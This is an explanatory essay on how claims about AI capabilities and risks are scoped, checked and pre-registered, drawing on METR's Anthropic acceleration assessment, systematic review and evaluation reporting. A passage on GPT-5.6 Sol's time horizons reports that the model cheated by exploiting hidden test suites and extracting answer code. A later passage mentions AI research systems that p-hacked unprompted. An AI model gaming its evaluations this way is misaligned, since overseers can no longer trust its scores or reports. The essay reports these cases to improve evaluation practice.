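# How facts about AI capabilities and risks are established, checked and recorded

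## What a verified claim about AI is, and what systematic review offers

People who argue about AI policy often disagree about facts, such as what a system can do, how often it fails and whom it has harmed, before they get to questions of values. Verifying a claim means putting it in a form that opponents can trace to its evidence and test for themselves. Most of the methods for doing this are older than AI. Medicine spent decades learning how to draw reliable conclusions from studies that vary in quality and sometimes contradict each other. Its main tool is the systematic review, which follows a written plan for finding, selecting, assessing and combining all the studies on a question.

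### One claim and two readers

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic worked this out from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Seven weeks later METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after spending about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably most of the reason.

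The claim came during a dispute about the dangers of AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just called for the industry to slow down. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump had dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax". A sceptic who thinks talk of runaway AI is salesmanship might read METR's conclusion, and so might a campaigner who wants development slowed.

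Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later the same month, and fast progress is good for the share price, so a sceptic would ask who paid METR. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies have given it access to their models and free usage. A sceptic would also examine the measure, because it is Anthropic's own. METR's central figure, growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate, comes from the company's version of an index that combines many test scores into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. Scores on tasks that are easy to mark may rise faster than useful ability does. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, in which case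 a return to normal growth would look like acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) noted that METR raised both doubts itself.

Even if the doubling is real, its cause still has to be established. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the mundane explanation, did not produce the change. It guesses, with a great deal of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. A sceptic would need to see the reasoning behind that estimate, because the claim that AI is speeding up AI progress depends on it.

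A campaigner who finds acceleration easy to believe, and suspects that the truth is worse, needs to know that METR counted models Anthropic has not released. The newer internal models raised METR's estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that on public models alone, one could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump. As for whether Anthropic has played acceleration down before, KSL quotes METR's judgement that the company's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

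Neither the sceptic nor the campaigner can see most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that the company redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions as commercially necessary and as a way to avoid giving others a roadmap for going faster. The sceptic therefore still cannot rule out that the figure is too high, nor can the campaigner rule out that it is too low.

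### What makes a claim verified

A verified claim is a factual statement whose scope, evidence and checks are on record, so that a doubter can trace and test it. The scope specifies the system, tasks, time period and comparison that the claim covers. The record of checks lists who looked for faults, what they found, and what they could not examine. A better test can still show that a verified claim is false, and a doubter may remain unconvinced. The definition excludes questions such as whether Anthropic *ought* to slow down, because no record of evidence could settle them.

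"AI is making Anthropic faster" cannot count as a verified claim because its scope is undefined. METR's much better wording is that, as of October 2026, Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate it managed between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. That claim has a defined scope, but its evidence is only partly public, so it is partly verified at best. A more modest claim does count as verified, namely that METR, given internal data of listed kinds, arrived at this estimate with these caveats. A sceptic can accept that without accepting the estimate. When the data stay closed, outsiders can often verify only that a competent party made a judgement, and on what terms.

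Claims about AI fall into three kinds, which call for different evidence: what a system can do, what has happened, and what may happen.

Evidence of what an AI system can do comes from evaluations, which are tests under stated conditions. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that AI agents could by then reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. One documented success proves that a system can do something at least once. A failure proves much less, because the system might have succeeded with better prompts or tools. This difference explains the wording of some safety announcements. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The phrase means neither that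 the models can provide such help nor that they probably cannot.

Claims about what has happened are checked against records, and the hard part is usually counting how often it happened. Bengio and colleagues find ample documentation that people use AI-generated content for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, but little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. This evidence supports the claim that criminals use AI for fraud, but it would not support a claim that AI has raised fraud by a third.

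Claims about causes belong here too, and they are the hardest to verify because they compare what happened with something that did not, in this case the pace Anthropic would have kept without Claude. Asking staff is a poor substitute for observing that pace. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not carry over to a whole company. METR (2026) had made a similar criticism in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, where it held that a staff survey provided little information about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

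Nobody can verify a forecast in advance, but a doubter can test the trend and assumptions behind it and the forecaster's past record. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic within twelve months, but added that it was not confident, having revised its view of the bottlenecks several times during the work. It is possible to check that METR looked and saw no such evidence, but the claim that no bottleneck exists is a guess about the future, even if a good one. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows, continues at its current rate or accelerates dramatically. A statement this broad is nearly impossible to refute, and is useful mostly as a caution against presenting a single path as established.

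Headlines tend to combine the three kinds of claim. "AI is building itself" can mean that Claude can finish most of a research task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, or that a model may one day produce its successor unaided. Separating these claims may show that sceptics and campaigners disagree mainly about the last.

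Four groups produce most of the evidence:

- Developers run the most tests and hold the internal data, from which they publish a selection in system cards (reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards) and in metrics such as the 26% figure, for which, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* noted, no standard method exists.
- Outside evaluators such as METR test models or review a developer's claims, within whatever access the developer grants.
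- Government institutes, among them the UK's AI Security Institute, test advanced models on behalf of the state and publish part of what they find.
- Academics devise benchmarks, run experiments and survey the field, mostly with systems that anyone can already use.

Results from a system's own developer are first-party evidence; results from anyone outside it are third-party evidence.

### Why medicine developed systematic review

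For much of the twentieth century, a doctor who wanted to know whether a treatment worked read a trial or two, or a review article by an eminent colleague. The colleague chose which studies to mention and rarely explained how. Two experts could cite different trials of the same drug and give opposite advice, and readers could not tell whether the evidence was divided or the experts had chosen different trials. In 1979 the British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane criticised his profession for having no critical summary, organised by specialty and regularly updated, of all the relevant randomised trials (trials that assign patients to a treatment by chance).

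The standard example of the harm caused by not reviewing trials together involves a short course of corticosteroids for women about to give birth too early. The first randomised trial, published in 1972, suggested that the treatment reduced deaths among the babies. More trials followed, several of them too small to be convincing alone, but nobody published a systematic review of them until 1989. Taken together, the trials showed that the treatment cut the odds of a baby dying from the complications of immaturity by 30 to 50%. Most obstetricians had not realised this, and tens of thousands of babies probably suffered or died as a result. The Cochrane Collaboration, founded in 1993 to produce and maintain systematic reviews, uses a plot of those early trials as its logo.

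A systematic review runs in this order:

1. **Question.** The reviewers write down which treatment they are asking about, in which patients, against what alternative and judged by what outcome.
2. **Protocol.** They publish their plan before they analyse the results, so that they cannot quietly fit the rules to the answer.
3. **Search.** They look for every relevant study, unpublished ones included, and record where and how they looked.
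4. **Selection.** At least two people apply the inclusion rules independently and log why they left a study out.
5. **Appraisal.** They examine each remaining study for flaws that could tilt its result, such as patients who dropped out or assessors who knew who had received the drug.
6. **Synthesis.** They combine the results, with statistics where the studies are alike enough and in words where they are not.
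7. **Grading.** They rate how much confidence the whole body of evidence deserves, often with a scheme called GRADE.
8. **Update.** They search again as new studies appear, and revise the conclusion if it no longer holds.

Systematic review requires reviewers to commit to their methods early and record what they do. It doesn't require them to be neutral, and few are. Its main benefit to opposed parties is that they can agree on a procedure before either knows whom the result will favour. Before METR began, the sceptic and the campaigner might well have agreed on a baseline period, on whether unreleased models count, and on giving Slack polls almost no weight. Now that the figure of 1.9 has been published, the sceptic has a reason to want the unreleased models dropped, and the campaigner has a reason to want the baseline period to start at a different date.

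An important difficulty in applying systematic review to AI is that there may be few independent studies to review. Reviewers of corticosteroids had a dozen trials by separate teams. On the pace of research inside Anthropic, there is one company's data and one outside investigation of it. Reviewers therefore have little to search for or pool, and must rely almost entirely on appraising the evidence they have.

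### Certification and synthesis

Policy scholars use the term "evidence certification" for deciding whether a single piece of evidence is credible, which is what appraisal does in these steps. They use "evidence synthesis" for drawing one conclusion from several pieces of evidence, which may conflict. This is the step where results are combined.

METR had to do certification and synthesis at the same time. Its evidence was the index, the staff polls, counts of code, figures on computing power and about 15 interviews. It had to certify these sources, which led it to trust the index with reservations and discount the polls, and synthesize them into an estimate of "around twice". METR's final range of 1.3 to 3 is wider than the index's own interval, presumably because it reflects doubts about the index as well as statistical noise.

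A review can check individual studies well but combine them badly, or the reverse. A reviewer who counts five papers on the same flawed benchmark as five separate confirmations has combined them badly, even if each paper's results are honestly reported. Pooling bad studies carefully produces a precise but wrong answer.

Assessing and synthesizing evidence about AI are both at an early stage. Medicine has explicit schemes for rating evidence, and fields without them can at least use peer review as a rough filter. Much of the evidence on advanced AI, including METR's assessment, first appears in company documents and blog posts that no journal has reviewed. Developers, critics and governments have no shared rules for judging whether such documents are credible. Large-scale synthesis is also recent, and the main attempts are the International AI Safety Report and a United Nations scientific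 panel.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to make decisions about AI while the evidence about its risks is still incomplete. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", because AI systems gain abilities quickly while evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

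Suppose a legislator read METR's assessment in November 2026 and wanted independent confirmation before acting. If METR is right, a year's delay would allow about two years of progress at the old rate, and more if the acceleration compounds. If the reported doubling in pace comes largely from an easy index and a slow baseline, a law based on it would rest on a mistaken picture of AI development, and fewer people would listen to the next warning. Calls for more evidence can also be a delaying tactic, as when tobacco companies spent decades pointing to inconclusive studies to hold off regulation. Alarm can be self-serving too, since a developer may profit from the belief that its product is formidable.

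Governments can use verified claims to fit a measure to the evidence on record, though the claims alone do not settle which measure to choose. For instance, a duty to report internal measurements needs far less proof than a ban on training new models, and the reports would add to the evidence that any later ban would need.

Two obstacles recur in all of this work. Developers control much of the evidence, and AI systems change faster than researchers can study them. Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), describes evaluations as "being outpaced by the progress they were built to measure".

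## Stating a claim precisely enough to check

People can argue about AI for a long time without noticing that they mean different things by the same sentence. To make a claim checkable, its author has to specify the system and its version, the date of the test, the configuration, the task, the measure of success, the comparison, and the population or setting to which the result applies. Configuration means everything besides the model that affects the result, such as prompts, tools, reasoning setting, number of attempts and budget. Writers easily forget to report it, yet changing it can affect a score more than switching to a new model does.

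### Rewriting a loose claim

The claim "AI can do a day's work alone" is too vague to test. A sceptic can cite a chatbot that got an invoice wrong, and a believer can cite an agent that wrote a working program overnight, without either example refuting the other. The claim becomes testable once the missing details are added, including which model it refers to, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) evaluated in June 2026.

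1. Name the system and version: "GPT-5.6 Sol can do a day's work alone." No test covers "AI", although Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts they audited draw conclusions about AI as a category. Even a model's name can be too loose, since OpenAI gave METR both the final version of Sol and a "railfree" variant.
2. Add the date, June 2026. Developers sometimes update a model without renaming it.
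3. Add the configuration: "working in METR's ReAct harness, without human help". A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and turns during a test. "Alone" now means that nobody stepped in between the start of the task and the end.
4. Replace "work" with a task: the software tasks in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite. Bookkeeping and nursing drop out of the claim.
5. Replace "can do" with a measure: "completes at least half of them, with cheating counted as failure".
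6. State the comparison. A day's work for whom? METR's yardstick is the time a skilled person would need, so "a day" becomes "eight hours for a skilled person". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against reading such figures as the time the model itself keeps running.
7. Limit the setting. The result applies to self-contained software tasks, and a day in an office with colleagues, interruptions and vague goals would need its own test.

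The claim now reads: in June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, working without human help in METR's ReAct harness, completed at least half of the Time Horizon 1.1 software tasks that take a skilled person about eight hours, with cheating counted as failure. This version is less striking, but someone with the model and the tasks could check whether it is false.

Scored this way, METR's data give an estimate of about 11.3 hours for the task length at which Sol succeeds half the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. The claim is probably true on these data, but they do not establish it, because the interval extends below eight hours. An employer might also object that a worker who fails half the time cannot do the job, and the task length at which Sol succeeds four times out of five would be shorter.

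### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The most important words in the claim are "with cheating counted as failure". METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. In one case, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same harness.

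To estimate a model's time horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of increasing length, measured by how long they take humans, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The result therefore depends heavily on a few long tasks and how they are scored.

| How METR scores cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
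| Discards them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure, 11.3 hours, puts Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest, 270 hours, is nearly seven working weeks.

Each scoring rule measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how long a task Sol will complete in the permitted way. This may understate its ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have succeeded without it. Counting cheating as success measures how well Sol obtains a passing mark by any means, which is useful to know if you worry about models gaming their supervisors, but it doesn't measure programming ability. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most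 informative long tasks, and if Sol cheats most where it struggles, the results on the remaining tasks overstate its ability. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, which shows how little the remaining data can rule out.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It also believes that the harness prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so some of Sol's apparent tendency to cheat may come from the configuration. METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It is therefore wrong to cite "11.3 hours, according to METR" as the reason for that conclusion.

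METR had a standard scoring rule before Sol's results came in, which gives some protection against picking a preferred number afterwards. Pre-registration, a time-stamped public record of the plan, lets outsiders see that the plan came first.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The disagreement over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, came from the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar games. An AI agent gets no instructions and has to explore each game, infer its rules and goals, and plan effective actions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

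The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. According to ARC Prize, the higher-scoring run cost about $19,000 and the other about $26,000.

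TNW's headline slightly overstates the point, though. ARC Prize says the adapter supplies memory but no knowledge of the games, so the model still has to work out the rules. Both scores are Astra's. Readers comparing models from different developers need the Standard score, because every model is tested under the same conditions. The adapter score is more informative for customers who will use Astra through software that keeps its reasoning. OpenAI included the 99.9% score in its launch announcement and described the benchmark as saturated.

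One widely repeated comparison was misleading because it mixed scores from different harnesses. It set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage made the same comparison without this caveat. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, an eightfold gain that is enough to show Astra was a big step forward.

### When a failure shows inability

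About five weeks before Astra came out, OpenAI found that its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was doing badly on ARC-AGI-3 for a reason other than lack of ability. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. With the two settings enabled, which retained its reasoning and condensed its conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. OpenAI has an obvious interest in showing that its model is better than its score, but a single genuine success refutes the claim that models cannot do something, whoever reports it. Anyone who had read the leaderboard in June and written that frontier models cannot get past the first level would have been wrong, even though every failure on the leaderboard was real.

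The claim that a model cannot do a task covers every configuration a competent user might reasonably build, while a failed test covers only the configuration tested. To support the broader claim, a tester needs evidence of adequate elicitation, which is the effort made to get a system's best performance in a test. She has to show that the model had the tools the task calls for and enough memory and budget to finish, that she tried more than one prompt and more than one attempt, that neither a bug in the test nor a refusal by the model explains the failures, and that by the end, more effort had stopped raising the score. Even then, she can claim at most that a team with a certain level of skill and a certain amount of time did not get the model to do the task.

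Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how much poor elicitation could lower a model's score. They start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of software bugs to fix, and estimate that nine successive downgrades, including the removal of reasoning and tools, would reduce it to 9.9%. The lower figure is an illustration and should not be cited as a measurement. Only three of the nine steps are based on direct comparisons on that benchmark, and each of those also switches to an older model. Gringras and Salahshoor interpolated the other six from the nearest public results, and they multiply the losses as if they were independent, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

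How much effort testers should put into eliciting a model's best performance depends on the claim they are testing. If a hospital plans to give its staff a free chatbot with default settings, a failure at those settings is direct evidence for its decision. A test at default settings can support a claim such as "this product, as our staff would use it, misses one diagnosis in five", but not "AI cannot diagnose". A safety case that relies on a model being unable to help build a weapon needs far more elicitation effort than either claim, because an attacker will not stop at the default settings.

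### What papers leave out

A reader can judge elicitation only if the paper describes it. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a thirteen-item reporting checklist for this purpose, VERSIO-AI. They also measured how often papers report some of the items, using the full texts they could obtain. They cite an earlier audit by Ko and colleagues (2025), which covered 159 medical papers in leading journals.

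| VERSIO-AI item | Gringras and Salahshoor: share of papers reporting it | Ko and colleagues: share reporting the nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exact model version | – | 96.9% |
| 2. Provider and access method | – | – |
| 3. Date of access or evaluation | 18.4% | 50.9% |
| 4. Tier within the model family, and why the authors chose it | – | – |
| 5. Capability frame: whether the claim is about the frontier, a deployed product or one tier | – | – |
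| 6. Comparator, its type and version | – | – |
| 7. Reasoning mode on or off | 21.2% | – |
| 8. Reasoning effort or budget | – | – |
| 9. Tools and retrieval | 5.6% | 6.3% (web access) |
| 10. Scaffolding, agent framework and turns | – | – |
| 11. Prompting strategy | 71.9% | 49.1% (exact prompt) |
| 12. Sampling settings and number of runs | – | 15.1% (randomness) |
| 13. Fit between conclusion and evidence | – | – |

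Among the items with figures, authors most often omit tool use, followed by the handling of randomness, the evaluation date and the reasoning mode. (The percentages for tools and reasoning count only papers whose model had those features.) Nearly all the papers in Ko and colleagues' sample named the model version, so readers of good medical journals usually know which model failed, but they rarely know whether it could search the web. Of the 3,052 papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could assess, 36 (1.2%) disclosed every configuration item that applied to them.

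Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that journals reject a paper without review if it omits the model's exact version, the capability frame or, where the model has one, the reasoning mode. Most papers could report all of this in about two sentences. The proposal is unsettled, because the checklist's separate specification sets a different minimum, the version and the evaluation date. Gringras and Salahshoor say they have not reconciled the two. I think the minimum should include the date, since it takes so little effort to report.

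### Whether the test measures the right thing

A paper could report all thirteen VERSIO-AI items and still test the wrong thing, because none of them covers the choice of task. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability or risk it is meant to measure. When Sol reads the hidden answer, its score goes up and the test no longer measures programming. A near-perfect score on unfamiliar games does not by itself establish general intelligence, even if TNW called the 99.9% "OpenAI's AGI number" in a headline.

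Tests lose construct validity in two common ways. They may cover only part of the ability they are meant to measure, as when a test of software engineering contains only short, routine coding exercises. They may also reward something else, as when graders give an answer higher marks because it is long and fluent.

*Measuring what matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how widespread such problems are. Its 29 expert reviewers studied 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and recorded what each set out to measure, which tasks it used and how it scored them. They found weaknesses in all three that undermine the conclusions people draw from the scores. Only about 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models, so a reader often cannot tell whether a two-point lead is more than luck. The paper's eight recommendations include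 defining the ability before building the test, choosing tasks that represent it, checking whether models have seen the questions in training, and analysing the errors. The review shows that benchmark builders often have not argued that their benchmarks are valid, though it does not prove that any given benchmark is invalid. A claim such as "the model reasons at graduate level" needs that argument as much as the score.

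### Claims about people who use AI

Many policy questions are about what people do with AI: whether it makes nurses more accurate or helps a novice make a toxin. Randomised trials, with access to an AI system as the treatment, can answer them. In May 2026 a group of researchers proposed 33 guidelines for such trials in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), together with a sentence into which any well-scoped finding should fit. In slightly simpler words, it runs:

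> Among [these people, doing this task], being assigned [this access to AI] changed [this human outcome] by an estimated [amount, with its confidence interval] compared with [what the others had] during [this period]. Any claim beyond [this scope] needs further evidence.

With invented numbers, a precise version of "AI makes lawyers more productive" might be: "Among 240 junior lawyers drafting standard leases during six weeks in spring 2026, being assigned Model X with default settings cut drafting time by an estimated 18% (95% confidence interval 9 to 27) compared with colleagues using the firm's usual templates. Any claim about senior lawyers, disputed contracts or other models needs further evidence." Under the guidelines, an author's inability to put a finding into this form is a typical sign of overreach.

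The template also avoids the word "uplift", which causes a lot of confusion because organizations use it differently. The think tank RAND uses it for any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it for studies of how bad actors might use AI to do harm, and OpenAI for changes in performance between versions of a model. Two reports can therefore have different findings about "uplift" and both be correct.

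The guidelines set out five principles for judging a trial, four of them from Shadish, Cook and Campbell's standard work on experiments. Most of the five guard against errors in a particular part of the claim.

- Internal validity protects the word "changed". The trial has to rule out other causes of the difference. People in the control group may use a chatbot on their phones, or the provider may update the model halfway through without telling anyone.
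- Construct validity protects the outcome. If the trial promises to measure writing quality and counts words, then a sound experiment has answered the wrong question.
- Statistical conclusion validity protects the estimated amount. With 30 people in each group, a trial has less than a 20% chance of detecting a moderate effect, and the effects it does detect will look too large, because only exaggerated ones stand out from the noise. For new causal claims the guidelines set a threshold of p < 0.005, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05.
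- External validity protects the scope. A result from computer science students with one version of one model may not hold for office workers with the next.
- Transparency, repeatability and verification apply to the whole sentence. Authors can disclose what they did, share their data and code, have an independent party confirm that the materials are complete, and finally have others repeat the work.

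When a claim describes the effect of an AI tool on people who were "assigned" it, the word covers everyone who was given access. Some of those people never open the tool, so the effect of access differs from the effect of use. A ministry that wants to buy licences mostly needs to know the effect of access.

Nobody has yet tested whether trials that follow the guidelines are more reliable, as the guidelines acknowledge. Only the parts borrowed from medicine and psychology have been in use for decades; the adaptations to AI are newer. Still, there is good reason to want the last principle. The guidelines cite a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which independent analysts reanalysed the data from published studies. The analysts reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original study 74% of the time, but came close to the original numbers in only 34% of cases.

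## Registering the plan before the results are known

A precisely worded finding can still be a fluke if the researcher ran many versions of the test and reported only the one that worked. Suppose she tests whether a language model rates job applications from men more highly, and in fact it does not. A single analysis at the usual 5% significance level has a 5% chance of finding a difference anyway. If she runs 11 independent analyses, the chance that all of them correctly find nothing is 0.95^11, or about 57%. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore about 43%, and it passes 50% with 14 analyses.

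The analyses overlap because they use the same applications and similar prompts, so the true figure is usually between 5% and 43%. A reader who knew about all 11 could correct for them, for instance by requiring a significance level of 0.05/11, or about 0.0045, for each. But if the paper mentions only one analysis, the reader won't know that a correction is needed.

Trying analyses until one is significant is called p-hacking. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes the case of Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab, whose findings about plate sizes and cartoon stickers shaped public policy. Investigators then discovered that the lab had often resliced its data until significant effects appeared, and journals retracted 18 of its papers. Honest researchers can p-hack in milder ways without noticing, because each choice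 seems reasonable when they make it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports that in a large replication project in psychology, 97% of the original studies had found significant results but only 36% of the replications did.

Pre-registration lets readers see how many analyses a researcher tried. Once her plan is on public record, she can still run other analyses, but readers can tell which ones she planned. According to Vaccaro, pre-registered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than others. We would expect this if registration curbs p-hacking, but people who register their studies may also be more careful in other ways.

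### PREP-Eval, stage by stage

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, adapts pre-registration to tests of AI systems. Its six-phase protocol is modelled on a standard late-1990s procedure for data-mining projects, and evaluators register their plan at the end of the third phase. A hospital, for example, could use the protocol to test whether a model can summarise discharge letters.

1. Goals and objectives. The hospital's team writes down why it is testing (to decide whether to buy the model) separately from what it will measure (how often a summary leaves out a drug). It also lists its resources, constraints and risks. Carro and colleagues insist on the separation because many evaluators choose a measure without stating the purpose it serves.
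2. Evaluation design. The team surveys existing methods, selects one and justifies the choice. It then specifies the analysis: 300 letters, two pharmacists marking each summary, and an omission rate that must be below 2%.
3. Project plan. The team adds a timeline and a list of deliverables, asks colleagues for comments, and submits the whole plan to a time-stamped repository.
4. Data collection. It pilots the set-up, runs the full test and cleans the data.
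5. Data analysis. It explores the data, carries out the planned analysis and checks how far the result depends on its assumptions.
6. Conclusions and review. It draws conclusions, notes lessons for next time and decides what to do. It then completes the registration by filing a final report alongside the original plan, in which it documents and explains every deviation.

The team therefore puts the purpose, measure, method and analysis on record before running the test, but this plan is not binding. PREP-Eval allows a team to return to an earlier phase, adjust the protocol after the pilot, and even adjust the analysis plan after a first look at the data. A medical statistician would object to that last change, because changing the analysis after seeing the data is how p-hacking happens. As a safeguard, the team must report the change. If the hospital drops 40 letters after noticing that the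 model fails on them, it has to disclose and explain this in its final report, and a reader can ask for the result with those letters included. A team can spare readers from having to ask by also reporting what the original plan would have produced, and by stating whether it had seen any results before changing the plan.

There is no evidence yet that PREP-Eval makes evaluations more reliable. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, the protocol's web page by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, lists six worked examples, which range from searching for prompts that make GPT-3 state falsehoods to choosing between two face recognition systems. Five apply the protocol to studies that already existed and the sixth is hypothetical, so none shows whether registering a plan changes what a team reports.

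### Proving that a private plan existed

PREP-Eval lets a team keep its registration private or share it only with a trusted third party. A laboratory that tests whether a model helps people make pathogens cannot publish its questions, and a developer may not want to reveal an unreleased product. Either can publish a hash of its plan before the results are known and use it later to prove that the plan came first.

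A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, which serves as the file's fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string to the file, or to construct two files with the same string. The procedure goes as follows:

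1. The laboratory saves its plan as a file and adds a long random string at the end.
2. It computes the hash and publishes it somewhere dated that it cannot edit afterwards, such as a public registry or a newspaper.
3. It runs the test.
4. It releases the file, to everyone or to an auditor who has agreed to keep it secret. Anyone who has the file can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

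If the hash of the plan and its random string matches the published hash, the plan existed in exactly that form on the date the hash was published. The random string stops outsiders from guessing the plan. Without it, someone who suspected that the plan was a filled-in standard template could hash every likely version until one matched.

A matching hash does not show that the laboratory wrote the plan before it saw any results, or that this was its only plan. A dishonest laboratory could publish several hashes and later open only the one whose prediction came true. A registry can reduce this problem by numbering each laboratory's hashes and expecting the laboratory to open or account for all of them by a fixed date.

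### Why registration is weaker for a released model

Registration works in a clinical trial because the patients' results do not exist yet. A researcher studying a released model, however, can get results in an afternoon. She can try 30 prompts, find one that gives the answer she wants, register that prompt, run it again and publish the result as a pre-registered finding. The finding will also seem reproducible, because anyone who runs the same prompt on the same model will probably get something similar.

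Registering the plan in advance matters most when researchers use language models as instruments, for example to classify thousands of documents or to stand in for human participants in an experiment. Vaccaro shows how much room researchers have for choice by simulating anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. The simulation covered 2,430 versions of the experiment, which differed in model family, system prompt, question, the distance and presentation of the anchor, and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, models appeared to be anchored much as humans are, not anchored at all, or pushed in the opposite direction. A researcher could pick three models that agree and present their agreement as proof that her result is robust.

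Thomas and colleagues cite studies in which autonomous AI research systems frequently p-hacked without being told to.

Vaccaro proposes a registration template for experiments with AI agents. Researchers use it to record the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings, the budget, the rules for discarding malformed or refused answers and, if another model marks the answers, that model's version and prompt. To claim that a result holds across several models, they must name all the models in advance and report the results for each one. They may change the design during the study if they have registered the rule for doing so, such as adding 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy falls below 20%.

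The template also asks how many prompts and models the researcher tried before registering, and whether the early results influenced her hypotheses. A reader who learns that she tried 15 prompts knows to discount the result. The reader still has to trust her to report the number truthfully. Vaccaro concedes that researchers can lie, but argues that a written record makes lying riskier.

### Waiting for the next model

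In Thomas and colleagues' protocol, a researcher develops her method on current models for as long as she likes, then registers the complete procedure and a rule defining which future models are eligible. She runs the confirmatory analysis on the first eligible model to come out. Because that model did not exist when she registered, she cannot have tuned her prompts to it, and readers do not have to take her word for that.

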